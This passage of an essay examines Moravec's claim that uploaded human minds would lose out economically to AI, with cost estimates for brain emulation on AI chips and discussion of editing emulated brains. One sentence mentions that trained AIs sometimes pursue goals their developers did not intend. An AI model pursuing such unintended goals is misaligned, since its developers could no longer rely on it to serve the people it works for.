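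The brain itself may be the greater burden. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions an estimate that an adult brain stores only about a billion bits, a millionth of Moravec's limit. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. If the estimate is anywhere near right, most of an upload's storage would describe how the brain is built, and comparatively little would hold what the person knows. An AI with the same knowledge could leave out most of the description of the brain.

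### A diver among dolphins

An upload's simulated body would also hinder its work. Moravec compared a human in cyberspace to someone in a deep diving suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins". Like the suit, the simulated body would sustain the human but make every action slower and more laborious than it is for minds that don't need one.

The translation would add to the load. Moravec imagined that an upload might see other programs as animals, plants or demons, data as books or treasure chests, and accounts as coins or gold. The computer would have to generate these scenes, and the emulated brain would have to turn them back into abstract thoughts. *The Senses Have No Future* (1997) restates the argument with a less fanciful example of a person with artificial eyes and an artificial visual cortex who reads a computer screen. The computer turns the text into an image, the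 eyes turn the image into signals, and the cortex works out which letters they represent. Sending the message straight to the parts of the brain that think about it would be much more efficient.

Moravec's deeper reason for expecting uploaded humans to be outcompeted was that the brain didn't evolve for abstract reasoning. He pointed out in *The Universal Robot* that our ancestors' survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and we aren't very good at it. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 decimal places, but went wrong after the 527th. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

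*Ripples and Puddles* describes a clerk who uses only a tiny part of the mind to copy or add figures and has to suppress the rest. The smell of the ink, a noise down the hall and worries about the family all compete for attention, and one missed digit can spoil the result. A forager loses little by dropping a berry, and the same alertness to their surroundings might save their life. An uploaded clerk would use computing power to run mental faculties the job doesn't need, and would then have to work hard to ignore them.

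In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec judged the average computer of the time to be a million times better than a person at arithmetic but a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. His argument about uploads therefore relies on AI catching up with humans in those three areas. That forecast was bold in 1992 but is much less so now that AI systems recognise images, hold conversations and do a lot of skilled office work.

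### Which advantages an upload would share

A human mind would still gain a great deal by becoming digital. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the advantages at greater length than Bostrom's list. Both mostly compare digital minds with living brains, whereas Moravec's argument depends on how an upload compares with an AI. The table sorts the main items with the second comparison in mind.

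| Advantage over a living brain | Uploaded human | De novo AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes, on fast enough hardware | Yes |
| Copying | Yes | Yes |
| Backup | Yes, including a return to a rested state | Yes |
| Readable design | Only if researchers come to understand the brain | Possible, though less so for trained networks |
| Exchangeable modules and skills | Difficult, especially for early emulations | Easier where minds share a format |
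| No inherited needs | No, unless someone edits them out | Mostly |

The first three would transform a human life. Neurons fire slowly, and their signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, so an emulation on sufficiently fast electronics could think faster than any living person. Copying a trained upload would avoid the two decades or more it takes to raise and train a person. An employer could save a copy of an upload when it was rested and go back to it whenever the working copy got tired, though the tired copy might object to being replaced. But AIs could do all of this too, so none of it would give an upload an advantage over them.

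AIs have an edge in the other three. Sotala notes that engineers can build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, and that it might even read its own design documents, which an upload wouldn't have. This advantage looks smaller than it did in 2012, because developers can't fully explain how trained networks work. Even so, they have access to every number in the network, they chose its overall structure, and they can train another with a different structure if the first performs poorly.

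Exchangeable modules would let minds trade abilities. Sotala describes a population in which one mind masters a skill and then passes it to all the others. He also mentions a proposed "codic cortex", which would perceive the structure of computer code as directly as our visual cortex perceives objects. A mind with one might see at a glance that two very different programs do the same thing. But minds can only swap memories or skills if they store them in the same format. According to the excerpt in AI Impacts, the first emulations wouldn't be able to make such swaps, because each person's brain encodes what it has learned in its own way.

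An upload would still tend to get bored, tired and lonely. In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview, Hanson says that emulations would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", even where those desires no longer served a purpose. If programmers wrote an AI by hand, they could specify its desires explicitly. Today's AIs are trained instead and sometimes pursue goals that their developers didn't intend, but even a badly trained one is unlikely to need rest.

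Small differences could decide the contest. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 percent faster than a rival gains more than an extra month every year. If the two were otherwise equal, the faster one would eventually win.

Speed itself has limits, though. Computers increasingly gain power from having more processors, and not from each processor getting faster, and some steps in a calculation have to wait for earlier ones. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from using n processors instead of one when a fraction f of the work can run on all of them at once:

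speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 95 of those hours are work that many processors could share. A thousand processors would finish the shared part in about six minutes, but the other five hours would remain, so the job would go only 19.6 times as fast. Even a million processors would make it slightly less than 20 times as fast. Sotala adds a caveat from the computer scientist John Gustafson: people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. In the original 100 hours, the thousand processors could do a thousand times as much of the shared work. For a mind, that might mean considering more things at once without thinking any faster.

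Amdahl's law also applies when someone hands part of a job to a faster tool, where f is the share handed over and n is how many times faster the tool works. Good tools would leave the human mind as the slowest part of the process, even if they removed most of the translation. This limits the obvious reply to Moravec, which is that an upload would use software, as office workers do now, and would never have to look at an account as a heap of gold. Suppose a program does 95 percent of a job a thousand times faster and the upload does the rest at its usual speed. The whole job goes 19.6 times as fast. An AI that could do all of it a thousand times faster would finish in about a fiftieth of the time the upload takes. This limit seems to be a stronger version of Moravec's point than the work of drawing treasure chests.

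### Comparative advantage when everyone rents computers

The argument so far suggests that AIs might do every job better than uploads. Comparative advantage, a standard idea in economics, suggests that this needn't put anyone out of work. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than others would, and even a person who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

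Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* illustrates this with a doctor. In an hour, a given amount of computing could produce $1,000 worth of medical advice, while a human doctor produces $200 worth. But the same computing could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. It therefore makes sense to use the AI for engineering and hire the human as the doctor, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

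The doctor keeps her job because her brain doesn't use computing, which is the resource AI is short of, but an uploaded doctor would need it. If she needed as much computing as the AI, each appointment would produce $200 worth of medicine with computing that could have produced $2,000 worth of engineering. The computer's owner would earn far more by renting it to someone else.

A second example shows how an upload could gain from trade and still go broke. Suppose all minds run on identical rented computers. An AI needs one computer and an upload needs ten. Both minds can produce designs or stories.

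| | AI on one computer | Upload on ten computers |
|---|---|---|
| Designs per hour | 10 | 4 |
| Stories per hour | 5 | 4 |
| Designs given up for each story | 2 | 1 |

The upload has a comparative advantage in stories because it gives up only one design to write each one. It can get at most two designs per story, since at any higher rate the AIs would write more stories themselves. In an hour, the upload could make four designs itself. If it instead wrote four stories and traded them at that rate, it would get eight designs, doubling its income.

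An AI can make ten designs an hour on one computer, so competition between AIs will push the rent for each computer up to about ten designs an hour. The upload runs on ten computers, so it owes about 100 designs an hour but earns only eight. Even if its engineers fit it onto a single computer without slowing it down, it would still earn eight designs an hour and owe about ten.

To cover its rent, the upload would have to produce at least as much per computer as an AI in at least one job, such as writing five stories an hour. A comparative advantage isn't enough. The upload needs an absolute advantage per unit of computing, unless it sells a product that AIs can't supply. Moravec's conclusion would therefore follow from a handicap far smaller than his thousandfold burden. Even 20 percent would be enough if it applied to everything the upload could sell.

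The same result follows from a more general model. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing. In the long run, a worker whose job AI has taken over earns the price of the computing that the AI would need to do the same work:

wage = A × c

Here A is the price of a unit of computing and c is the number of units an AI would need to do the same work. A person with a living brain would earn a positive wage of A × c. An upload would also owe A × u for the u units it runs on, so it breaks even only if c is at least as large as u. The price A makes no difference, because cheaper computing would cut the upload's wage and its bill by the same proportion. In the example, an AI could write the upload's four stories with 0.8 of a computer's time, so the upload earns the rent on 0.8 computers and owes the rent on ten.

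Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because otherwise workers could set up a zone without AI and go on producing as they used to. He warns that this reasoning fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Uploads would always face this competition, because even in a zone of their own they would need computers, which AIs would also be bidding for.

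People with living brains could face a milder form of the problem, because they compete with AI for land and energy. Noahpinion notes that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but most disappeared because motor vehicles made better use of the urban land and human effort that horses required. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that people could have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy food. In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and the labour shortage would push pay back up. If AIs can do the same work, they can fill the shortage, and wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly finds no economic law that guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

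### Open competition, no other income and a lasting handicap

Moravec's argument withstands the objection from comparative advantage only if three assumptions about the economy and the minds in it hold. The first is open competition, meaning that computers go to whoever pays most for them and anyone can run as many copies of an AI as they can afford. Copying drives up the rent on computers. Sotala, following Hanson, expects people to keep copying a productive mind until one more copy would earn only enough to pay for its hardware. If AIs were hard to copy, some computers would stand idle and an upload might rent one for very little.

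Governments could restrict the competition, but measures that protected people with living brains might harm uploads. Noahpinion favours some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land that people need. This would help people who need land for food and housing, but it would hurt uploads, which run in data centres, by keeping the price of computing high. To help uploads, a government would have to reserve computing for them or subsidise it.

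The second assumption is that uploads have no income except what they earn by working. Moravec's own writings contain exceptions. In *The Universal Robot*, he imagined production moving into space and leaving the Earth as a subsidised nature preserve for humans. At the end of *Pigs in Cyberspace*, vast minds remember people from the past in such detail that those people live again inside the memory. The remembered people need no income because they exist as another mind's thoughts. An upload that owned enough computers could also live on the income from renting them to other minds.

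The third assumption, that uploads would have a lasting handicap, is the hardest to judge. An upload that was temporarily behind could borrow money or slow down until it caught up, so Moravec's argument requires the gap to persist. The history of software gives some reason to think that the gap could grow. Sotala cites a test problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. An upload would benefit from faster hardware as much as an AI would. But it could benefit from most new ways of thinking only by giving up some of its old ones, whereas an AI's developers could just replace the old method. One planning problem can't show how far the algorithms of thought would improve, and engineers could also find more efficient ways to simulate neurons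 without changing the mind they produce. Still, an upload that kept the brain's organisation would forgo some improvements that its competitors could use.

Moravec's argument also requires uploaded humans to be at a disadvantage in every job that pays. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competition will push pay towards the cost of computing wherever machines can measure the results of the work. Pay should stay higher where results are hard to measure, until someone finds a way to measure them. Moravec allowed for an exception, art with a human flavour. If buyers wanted a story because a human mind had written it, no AI could supply it at any price. But he expected such art to support only a few people, and in 1997 he described such niches as momentary.

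Uploads would also have no handicap in a period when they existed and comparable AI did not, the situation Hanson set out to study. And an upload could try to remove the parts of itself that caused the handicap. In 1992 Moravec wrote that uploads might feel a great economic incentive to do this. Later, in *The Senses Have No Future*, he wrote that most of them would be "compelled" to.

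## What an emulated brain would cost to run compared with AI

Moravec had to guess how large an uploaded human's handicap would be. The LessWrong memo that predicts human-level AI well before human emulation estimates the handicap in chips and dollars. Its central figure is $40,000 for an hour of emulation on 20,000 AI chips, compared with about $200 for an hour of a skilled worker's time. These figures are rough, like the memo's time estimates, and the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix with the hardware calculations. But the arithmetic is simple enough to check, and most of it is correct.

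### From synapses to chips

The calculation starts from a model that Zanichelli and colleagues use as a reference point. It divides each neuron into five compartments, and its synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after use. The computer updates everything in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per simulated second. At that rate each neuron takes 3.45 million operations a second and each synapse takes 80,000. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, that gives:

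neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second

Synapses account for about 98 percent of the computation. The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used by AI companies, can do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second of the kind a brain model needs. It is much faster at the large matrix multiplications used in AI, but a brain model can't use that speed because the brain's wiring is sparse. At the slower rate, the computing alone would take about 209,000 H100s. Reading the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would be even harder, and the memo puts the realistic total at 400,000 to a million chips.

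Nearly all of this work is wasted, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second and nothing happens at its synapses between spikes. An event-driven simulation updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how far its state has decayed since the last one. That takes about 100 operations per spike, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. Total computation falls by much less, perhaps a factor of 10 to 50, because the neurons still need constant updates and the chips have to pass spikes to one another.

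Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce the memory an emulation needs, because even an idle synapse has to keep its state. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Synapses that can also learn need about 5 petabytes, or about 3.5 if the computer stores some numbers less precisely. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3.5 petabytes takes about 44,000 H100s.

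The memo nevertheless gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 in the middle. The lower figures depend on engineers being able to delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. Weak synapses might well matter to a person's memories, so 40,000 seems the safer figure for a faithful emulation. Schons also gets 20,000 chips, but for the simplest possible neurons, so the agreement gives the memo's estimate less support than it seems to.

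A recent simulation supports the idea that memory determines how large a machine is needed. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. Most of that is ordinary memory, which is slower than the memory in an H100. An emulation might save money by keeping idle synapses in ordinary memory too, though it would probably run more slowly.

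CerebroSim also saves memory in a way that wouldn't work for an upload. Its connections are random, within statistical limits taken from brain scans, and they never change, so the program can discard a synapse and later regenerate it exactly from the same random seed. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22 percent of the original amount. But a real person's synapses record what that person has learned, so a random seed couldn't regenerate them.

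### The price of an hour

At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The memo's author thinks an emulation could run at up to five times human speed, which would cut the cost of an hour of thought to as little as $8,000. An hour of the emulation's thought would therefore cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of the skilled worker's time.

The $2 price is out of date. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that H100 rental prices had risen 35 percent since January. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 as the price customers paid in mid-October and $3.53 as the median advertised price. At $2.74, the 20,000 chips cost about $55,000 an hour, and an hour of thought costs 55 to 274 times as much as the worker.

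According to *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026), customers of the cloud company Nebius recently paid an average of $1.34 an hour for spare H100s, against a list price of $4.50. But Nebius can take them back at any time, so an upload running on them would have to save several petabytes of its state regularly or risk losing its most recent experiences. It would also need thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes Elon Musk as saying in December that large, well-connected blocks of chips were getting more expensive, while blocks of fewer than about 5,000 were getting cheaper.

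### Why more chips don't bring much more speed

Living neurons all work at once, but the chips in an emulation have to keep in step. A spike in one 0.1-millisecond step may affect a neuron on another chip in the next, so in the memo's calculation every chip finishes its step and exchanges spikes before any of them can go on. At human speed, this leaves 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each step. At N times human speed, it leaves:

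time per step = 100/N microseconds

With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for everything else. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, so the chips couldn't finish updating their neurons in time. Adding chips would give each one fewer neurons but wouldn't make messages travel faster. At a hundred times human speed, a step would last one microsecond, which is less than the 1.07 microseconds a message takes to make a single hop on LineShine.

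The messages are also too small for network links, which work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages in CerebroSim average 357 bytes and would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity if sent separately, so the program has to bundle them.

Even very small models run into this problem. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a record speed of 22.7 times real time for a standard model of a patch of cortex. The model has about 77,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of the number in a human brain, and it ran on four chips that keep their memory right next to their processors. On eight chips, the best speed fell to 15.6 times real time. Updating the neurons was the shortest stage, and the rest of the time went on collecting, sending and delivering spikes. On-chip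 memory is also scarce. At the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain would need more than two million of these chips.

These speeds are far below what people used to expect. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson thought a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human. Each step would then last a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so a signal couldn't cross a large data centre within one step.

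However, the memo's fivefold limit applies to rented AI chips and isn't a law of physics. Signals in a living brain also take time to arrive. At 120 metres a second, a nerve signal needs about 0.8 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. In an emulation running a thousand times faster, that signal would still have 0.8 microseconds to arrive, enough time for light to travel about 250 metres. Feng and colleagues already use these delays. The average message in their model isn't due for 76 steps, so the program can send many spikes early while the processors do other work. A purpose-built machine that kept neighbouring neurons on the same chip might therefore run much faster than the memo's limit.

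Running an emulation faster doesn't necessarily make its thinking cheaper. If it needs a hundred times as much hardware to think a hundred times as fast, each thought costs the same as before. The extra speed would help the emulation meet a deadline, but it would reduce the cost of an hour of thought only if the same chips did more work.

### What the same chips could do for AI

The memo assumes that one running copy of a leading AI model occupies 8 to 16 H100s. The 20,000 chips that run one emulated person could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the AI, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each. At $2.74 per chip per hour, a copy that uses 8 to 16 chips costs $22 to $44 an hour, much less than the skilled worker costs.

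Emulated brains and AI can also be compared by the text they produce. AI companies count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 of them. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running freely downloadable models on rented chips at $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output, if the chips are always busy. Even at the higher price, $55,000 would buy about 157 billion tokens, enough for some 50 million such documents, compared with the one or two that an emulated person might finish in the same hour.

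Counting only finished words makes the AI look cheaper than it is, because a capable system may also write a great deal of reasoning that it later discards. But even if it discarded 999 tokens for every one it kept, it could produce about 50,000 documents for the price of an hour of emulation. To be worth that price, the emulated author would have to be extraordinarily good, or able to do something the AI couldn't do at all.

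The supply of chips would also limit the number of uploads. The memo uses a forecast that the world's AI chips would together equal about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each upload needed 20,000 H100s, that would be enough for 2,000 uploads if the chips were used for nothing else, or 20 if uploads got 1 percent of them.

On these figures, an upload needs 200 to 2,500 times as many chips as one copy of the AI, and even a 20 percent handicap would bankrupt an upload that lives on its wages. Moravec guessed a factor close to a thousand, but he attributed it to simulating the body and its surroundings. These figures leave those out, so the whole handicap comes from simulating the brain one synapse at a time.

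### How far the estimate could be wrong

The biggest uncertainty is how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that published estimates of the computing needed to emulate a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. The memo's model is near the lower end. It divides each neuron into five compartments, but some researchers think hundreds may be needed. Simulating the neurons takes most of the computing in an event-driven simulation, so multiplying their compartments by a hundred would raise the requirement to about 230,000 chips. If an emulation had to follow individual molecules, no foreseeable computer could run it.

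The estimate could also be much too high. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing it would take to do everything the brain does, by any method. His central figure was 10^15 operations a second, hundreds of times less than the event-driven simulation uses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 and reports that estimates in the literature range from 10^15 to 10^17. None of these figures comes with a method for matching the brain, and the paper warns that 10^16 operations a second wouldn't necessarily reproduce a human mind.

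The table shows what an hour of thought at human speed would cost under each assumption, at the October price of $2.74 per chip. The last three rows count only computing, at the same 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second per chip.

| Assumption | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Update every synapse at every step | 400,000–1,000,000 | $1.1–2.7 million |
| Event-driven, with 100 times as many compartments | 230,000 | $630,000 |
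| Event-driven, keeping every synapse | 40,000 | $110,000 |
| Event-driven, deleting some weak synapses | 20,000 | $55,000 |
| Event-driven, deleting more of them | 10,000 | $27,000 |
| The brain's task at 10^17 operations a second | 1,500 | $4,100 |
| The brain's task at 10^16 | 150 | $410 |
| The brain's task at 10^15 | 15 | $41 |

In the last row, an hour of thought costs about a fifth as much as an hour of the skilled worker's time. But 15 chips hold only 1.2 terabytes. If a mind needed the 125 terabytes that Moravec allowed for a brain, it would take about 1,600 chips just to store that much, at roughly $4,300 an hour. The cheapest case therefore requires a great deal of compression as well as very efficient computing.

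Brain-like chips, which do most of their work only when a spike arrives, might lower the cost. The Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but holding the synapses would take more than 1,300, so memory is again the main constraint. Schöfmann and colleagues add that some chips of this type limit the precision of synapse strengths or the ways neurons can behave, which could be a serious drawback when copying a particular person.

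Electricity would be a large cost even if the chips were free. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse, which is among the best results so far. If each of 170 trillion synapses received one spike a second, the emulation would use about 2.2 megawatts. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $220 an hour, slightly more than the skilled worker. A whole brain would probably use more energy per spike than the small model they tested, because its signals would have to travel further.

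### Compressing an emulation

The most promising way to make emulations much cheaper is distillation, which AI developers already use to train a small network to imitate a large one. Engineers could run a full emulation for a while, record what it does and train a smaller network to do the same.

How well this would work depends on what the small network could learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a replacement for each region on all the spikes that enter and leave it, which would provide a huge amount of data. If they could use only what the emulated person said and did, training would be far slower, and the result would be closer to the computer in Moravec's eyeglasses than to an emulation.

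The memo's author guesses that engineers could capture the next few seconds of someone's behaviour fairly cheaply, but is much less confident about how a person's memories and beliefs develop over months or years. To learn that, the small network might need records of an emulation living through those years. At $11,000 to $55,000 per hour of experience, a year would cost roughly $96 million to $480 million. This expense wouldn't rule out the project, because it could be spread across many copies. But the emulated person would have to live through those years, perhaps several times under different conditions, and might reasonably object.

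Engineers compressing an emulated brain would also have to decide what they can leave out. A network that kept someone's professional skills but dropped their childhood memories might be cheap to run and employable, but it would be a poor way for that person to survive. Preserving the whole person would mean keeping abilities and habits that no employer would pay for.

### Whether AI would stand still

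A gap of 40 to 200 times sounds enormous, but computing costs have fallen by more than that before. Each halving of the cost removes a factor of two, so closing the gap takes between five and eight halvings:

2^5.3 ≈ 40 and 2^7.6 ≈ 200

How fast the cost falls would depend mainly on memory, which has improved more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer, in 2024. Processing power rose about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold, so memory doubled about every 2.2 years. If memory for the same money kept doubling at that rate, an emulation would be as cheap as the skilled worker in about 12 to 17 years. El Capitan already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, roughly enough to emulate one person. But costs may not fall every year. The rise in rental prices during 2026 undid nearly half of one halving in cost,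 and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that demand for AI has pushed up the price of memory too.

Five to eight halvings in the cost of computing could make an upload as cheap as a living worker, whose pay doesn't fall just because chips get cheaper. AI's costs would fall too, so the upload would remain just as far behind AI. To catch up, emulations would need savings specific to them, such as better ways to simulate neurons or much better compression, while AI developers would be looking for savings as well.

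An upload would therefore not necessarily cost more than a living person, since it costs less in the cheapest case in the table. The fivefold speed limit also depends on today's hardware. The conclusion that uploads cost more than AI holds across more of the estimates. The difference is large for every model that keeps the brain's synapses, and it disappears only near 10^15 operations a second, where an upload would need about 15 chips and an AI already runs on 8 to 16. Even there, the AI would probably still be cheaper, because its developer could use the same compression methods without having to keep anyone's memories intact.

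## Redesigning an uploaded mind step by step

Cheaper chips would help uploads and AIs alike, so an upload that wanted to catch up with AIs would have to change itself. Moravec expected uploads to start doing this almost at once. In *After Life* they adjust their speed, patience and memory, mostly because they can. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* they give up their bodies, their senses and finally their ways of thinking, because keeping them would take too many resources.

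### Speed, patience and memory

Speed is the easiest thing to change, because engineers can run the same program on a faster computer without understanding the mind. Moravec's upload thinks a thousand times faster than before, so in an awkward social situation it has time to read an entire etiquette book before it replies. A two-second pause in a conversation would feel like 33 minutes to the upload. At five times human speed, the limit in the LessWrong memo, it would feel like 10 seconds.

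The drawback is that the outside world seems to slow down. If a lamp comes on one second after someone presses a switch, an upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain waits almost 17 minutes for it. Some of a brain's update rules link two events only if they happen within a certain time of each other, so the upload might have to reason its way to a connection that a child would learn without trying. A simulated room could run at the upload's speed, but factories and living people couldn't.

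Long waits would also be boring, so the next edit is to delay boredom. Boredom stops people from wasting time on things that get them nowhere, as Moravec points out, so an upload that delayed it too much could spend subjective years on a hopeless problem. This edit requires some understanding of the brain, because engineers would need to know which circuits produce boredom, what else those circuits do, and how far they could safely turn them down.

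Moravec describes a robot earlier in the same essay that shows how sensitive such a setting can be. The robot receives a "trouble" message when something goes wrong. When it recognises a situation that has often come before trouble, it generates a weaker warning, and in time it learns to anticipate the warnings too. If each warning is 90 percent as strong as the one it anticipates, the warning ten steps back has about 35 percent of the original strength, enough to make the robot careful. At 105 percent per step, it would be 63 percent stronger than the original message. Moravec notes that a chain of warnings that fails to weaken could grow into a crippling phobia, and a chain of success messages into an addiction. A brain must have many unlabelled settings like this.

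The upload then needs more memory, since at a thousand times human speed it lives through about 83 years in a month. Unlike a computer, a brain has no separate memory store to enlarge. The synapses that hold its memories also do its processing, so engineers would have to add new ones that could work with the old ones. They would also have to decide how much the upload should forget, because a mind that kept every detail might find it harder to tell which ones mattered.

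Merging memories is most plausible for two copies of the same upload, because engineers could save its state before copying it. For each synapse that both copies still had, they could then calculate:

merged strength = original strength + change in copy A + change in copy B

This might work where the copies had changed different synapses. If both had strengthened the same synapse for unrelated reasons, the sum of the two changes could be wrong for either memory. Moravec suggests labelling each memory with the body it happened in, so that the upload could make sense of having been in two places at once. Merging the memories of two different people would be much harder, because their brains never shared a starting state.

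### Giving up the body, the senses and the old ways of thinking

None of these changes reduces the computing resources an upload needs, and extra memory increases them. By contrast, the changes in *Pigs in Cyberspace* are meant to make an upload more efficient.

First, simpler programs replace the body simulation and the sensory parts of Moravec's upload, producing roughly the same effect in its consciousness. The upload still experiences places, colours, smells and faces, but the computer represents only the details the upload would notice. In a virtual library, for instance, a book might have no title until the upload looked at it.

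To build those programs, engineers would need to know exactly what signals the sensory areas exchange with the rest of the brain, and what else those areas do. People use some of the same visual areas to imagine things as to see them, so an upload without those areas might no longer be able to picture its mother's face. It's also hard to predict what someone will notice. A faint smell that a person ignores nearly every day may one day remind them of a childhood kitchen, and a program that left out the smell would prevent them from having that memory triggered.

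As in Moravec's surgery, a replacement could match the old tissue at first but learn differently afterwards. After a few years, the upload could have tastes and habits that it would not otherwise have developed.

Despite the risk, these changes would save little computation. Simulating the body probably takes little computation compared with simulating the brain. If, for illustration, the sensory areas contained a third of the brain's synapses and their replacements needed no computation, an upload running on 20,000 chips would still need about 13,300. That is 830 to 1,670 times as many as an AI that runs on 8 to 16 chips, down from 1,250 to 2,500 times as many.

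Moravec also expected the upload to remain at a disadvantage after this stage, and to start replacing its innermost mental processes with programs bought from AIs. To replace multiplication, which is about the simplest case, engineers would have to detect when the upload intended to multiply, read the two numbers from its neural activity and send them to an ordinary processor. They would then have to write the answer back in a form that made the simulated neurons respond as if the upload had just worked it out.

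An upload could easily check a multiplication program it had bought, because multiplication has right answers. It couldn't easily check a program for judging business partners or deciding what to work on, because such a program has to contain some view of what counts as a good outcome. An upload that installed one would partly be adopting the seller's view. Moravec thought the mind at the end of this process would have wonderful clarity and breadth of understanding but would no longer be human.

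Nearly all of the reduction in hardware comes from this last stage. To run on 16 chips instead of 20,000, an upload would have to cut its hardware by 99.9 percent, and dropping the senses achieves only a third of that reduction.

### Why brains are hard to edit

By the memo's figures, an average neuron has about 2,000 synapses, so changing one neuron can directly affect up to 2,000 others, and through them up to four million. The real numbers are lower because many connections overlap, but engineers would rarely be able to change one part of a brain without affecting the rest.

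Psychologists have proposed that the mind contains specialised modules for such things as recognising faces, detecting cheats and feeling jealousy. As Sotala explains, a module in this sense is a kind of processing and needn't sit in any one part of the brain. So even if there is a jealousy module, engineers might not be able to isolate and remove it.

Computers keep software separate from hardware so that people can run many programs on many machines. There was no evolutionary pressure for brains to do this, because each brain only has to run one mind. The molecule ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy, but it also carries signals between brain cells. When it breaks down it produces adenosine, which quiets neurons and seems to be a major cause of sleepiness. An engineer who deleted adenosine from an emulation to stop it getting tired would also remove a limit on its neural activity.

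Uploading solves only part of this problem. The emulation program could move from one computer to another, but the person's ways of thinking would still be mixed up with the simulated chemistry. Engineers might be able to leave out some of that chemistry, since a molecule can affect when neurons fire without doing anything important for thought. Brains are also good at compensating for damage, but they may compensate for an upgrade in the same way and cancel its effect.

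Brain functions also evolved on top of one another, so each depends on a balance with the others. Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7, may be an example. Children with the condition are extremely sociable and often talk fluently, but they struggle with simple problems about shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has suggested that their frontal areas are close to normal in an otherwise reduced brain, so signals from those areas dominate too often. If he is right, enlarging the frontal areas of a healthy brain might have similar effects. His explanation is disputed. The children may talk well simply because they practise what they can do, and careful testing finds grammatical mistakes in their speech.

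Bostrom and Sandberg warn in *The Wisdom of Nature* that tampering with complex evolved systems we don't understand often disappoints or backfires. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe restate the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). For any proposed enhancement, it is useful to ask why evolution hasn't already made the change. If a brain could improve its memory just by producing more of some chemical, doing so probably has a hidden drawback.

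The reasons evolution didn't make a change sometimes won't apply to an upload. Bigger brains need more food and make childbirth more dangerous, but neither would matter to a program. Evolution also favoured people who had more surviving children, whereas an upload might only want to be better at physics. More changes could therefore be worth trying, but that doesn't make them safe, because evolution has never tested a much larger human brain. Hanson thinks the brain's tangled code may be a strength, but it also makes the brain harder to edit.

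### Trying changes on copies

Engineers could also look for improvements by trial and error. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes changing an emulation's software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Engineers would make thousands or even millions of copies and start each new round from the ones that performed best. They could compare teaching methods in the same way, which would be gentler because brains can already learn.

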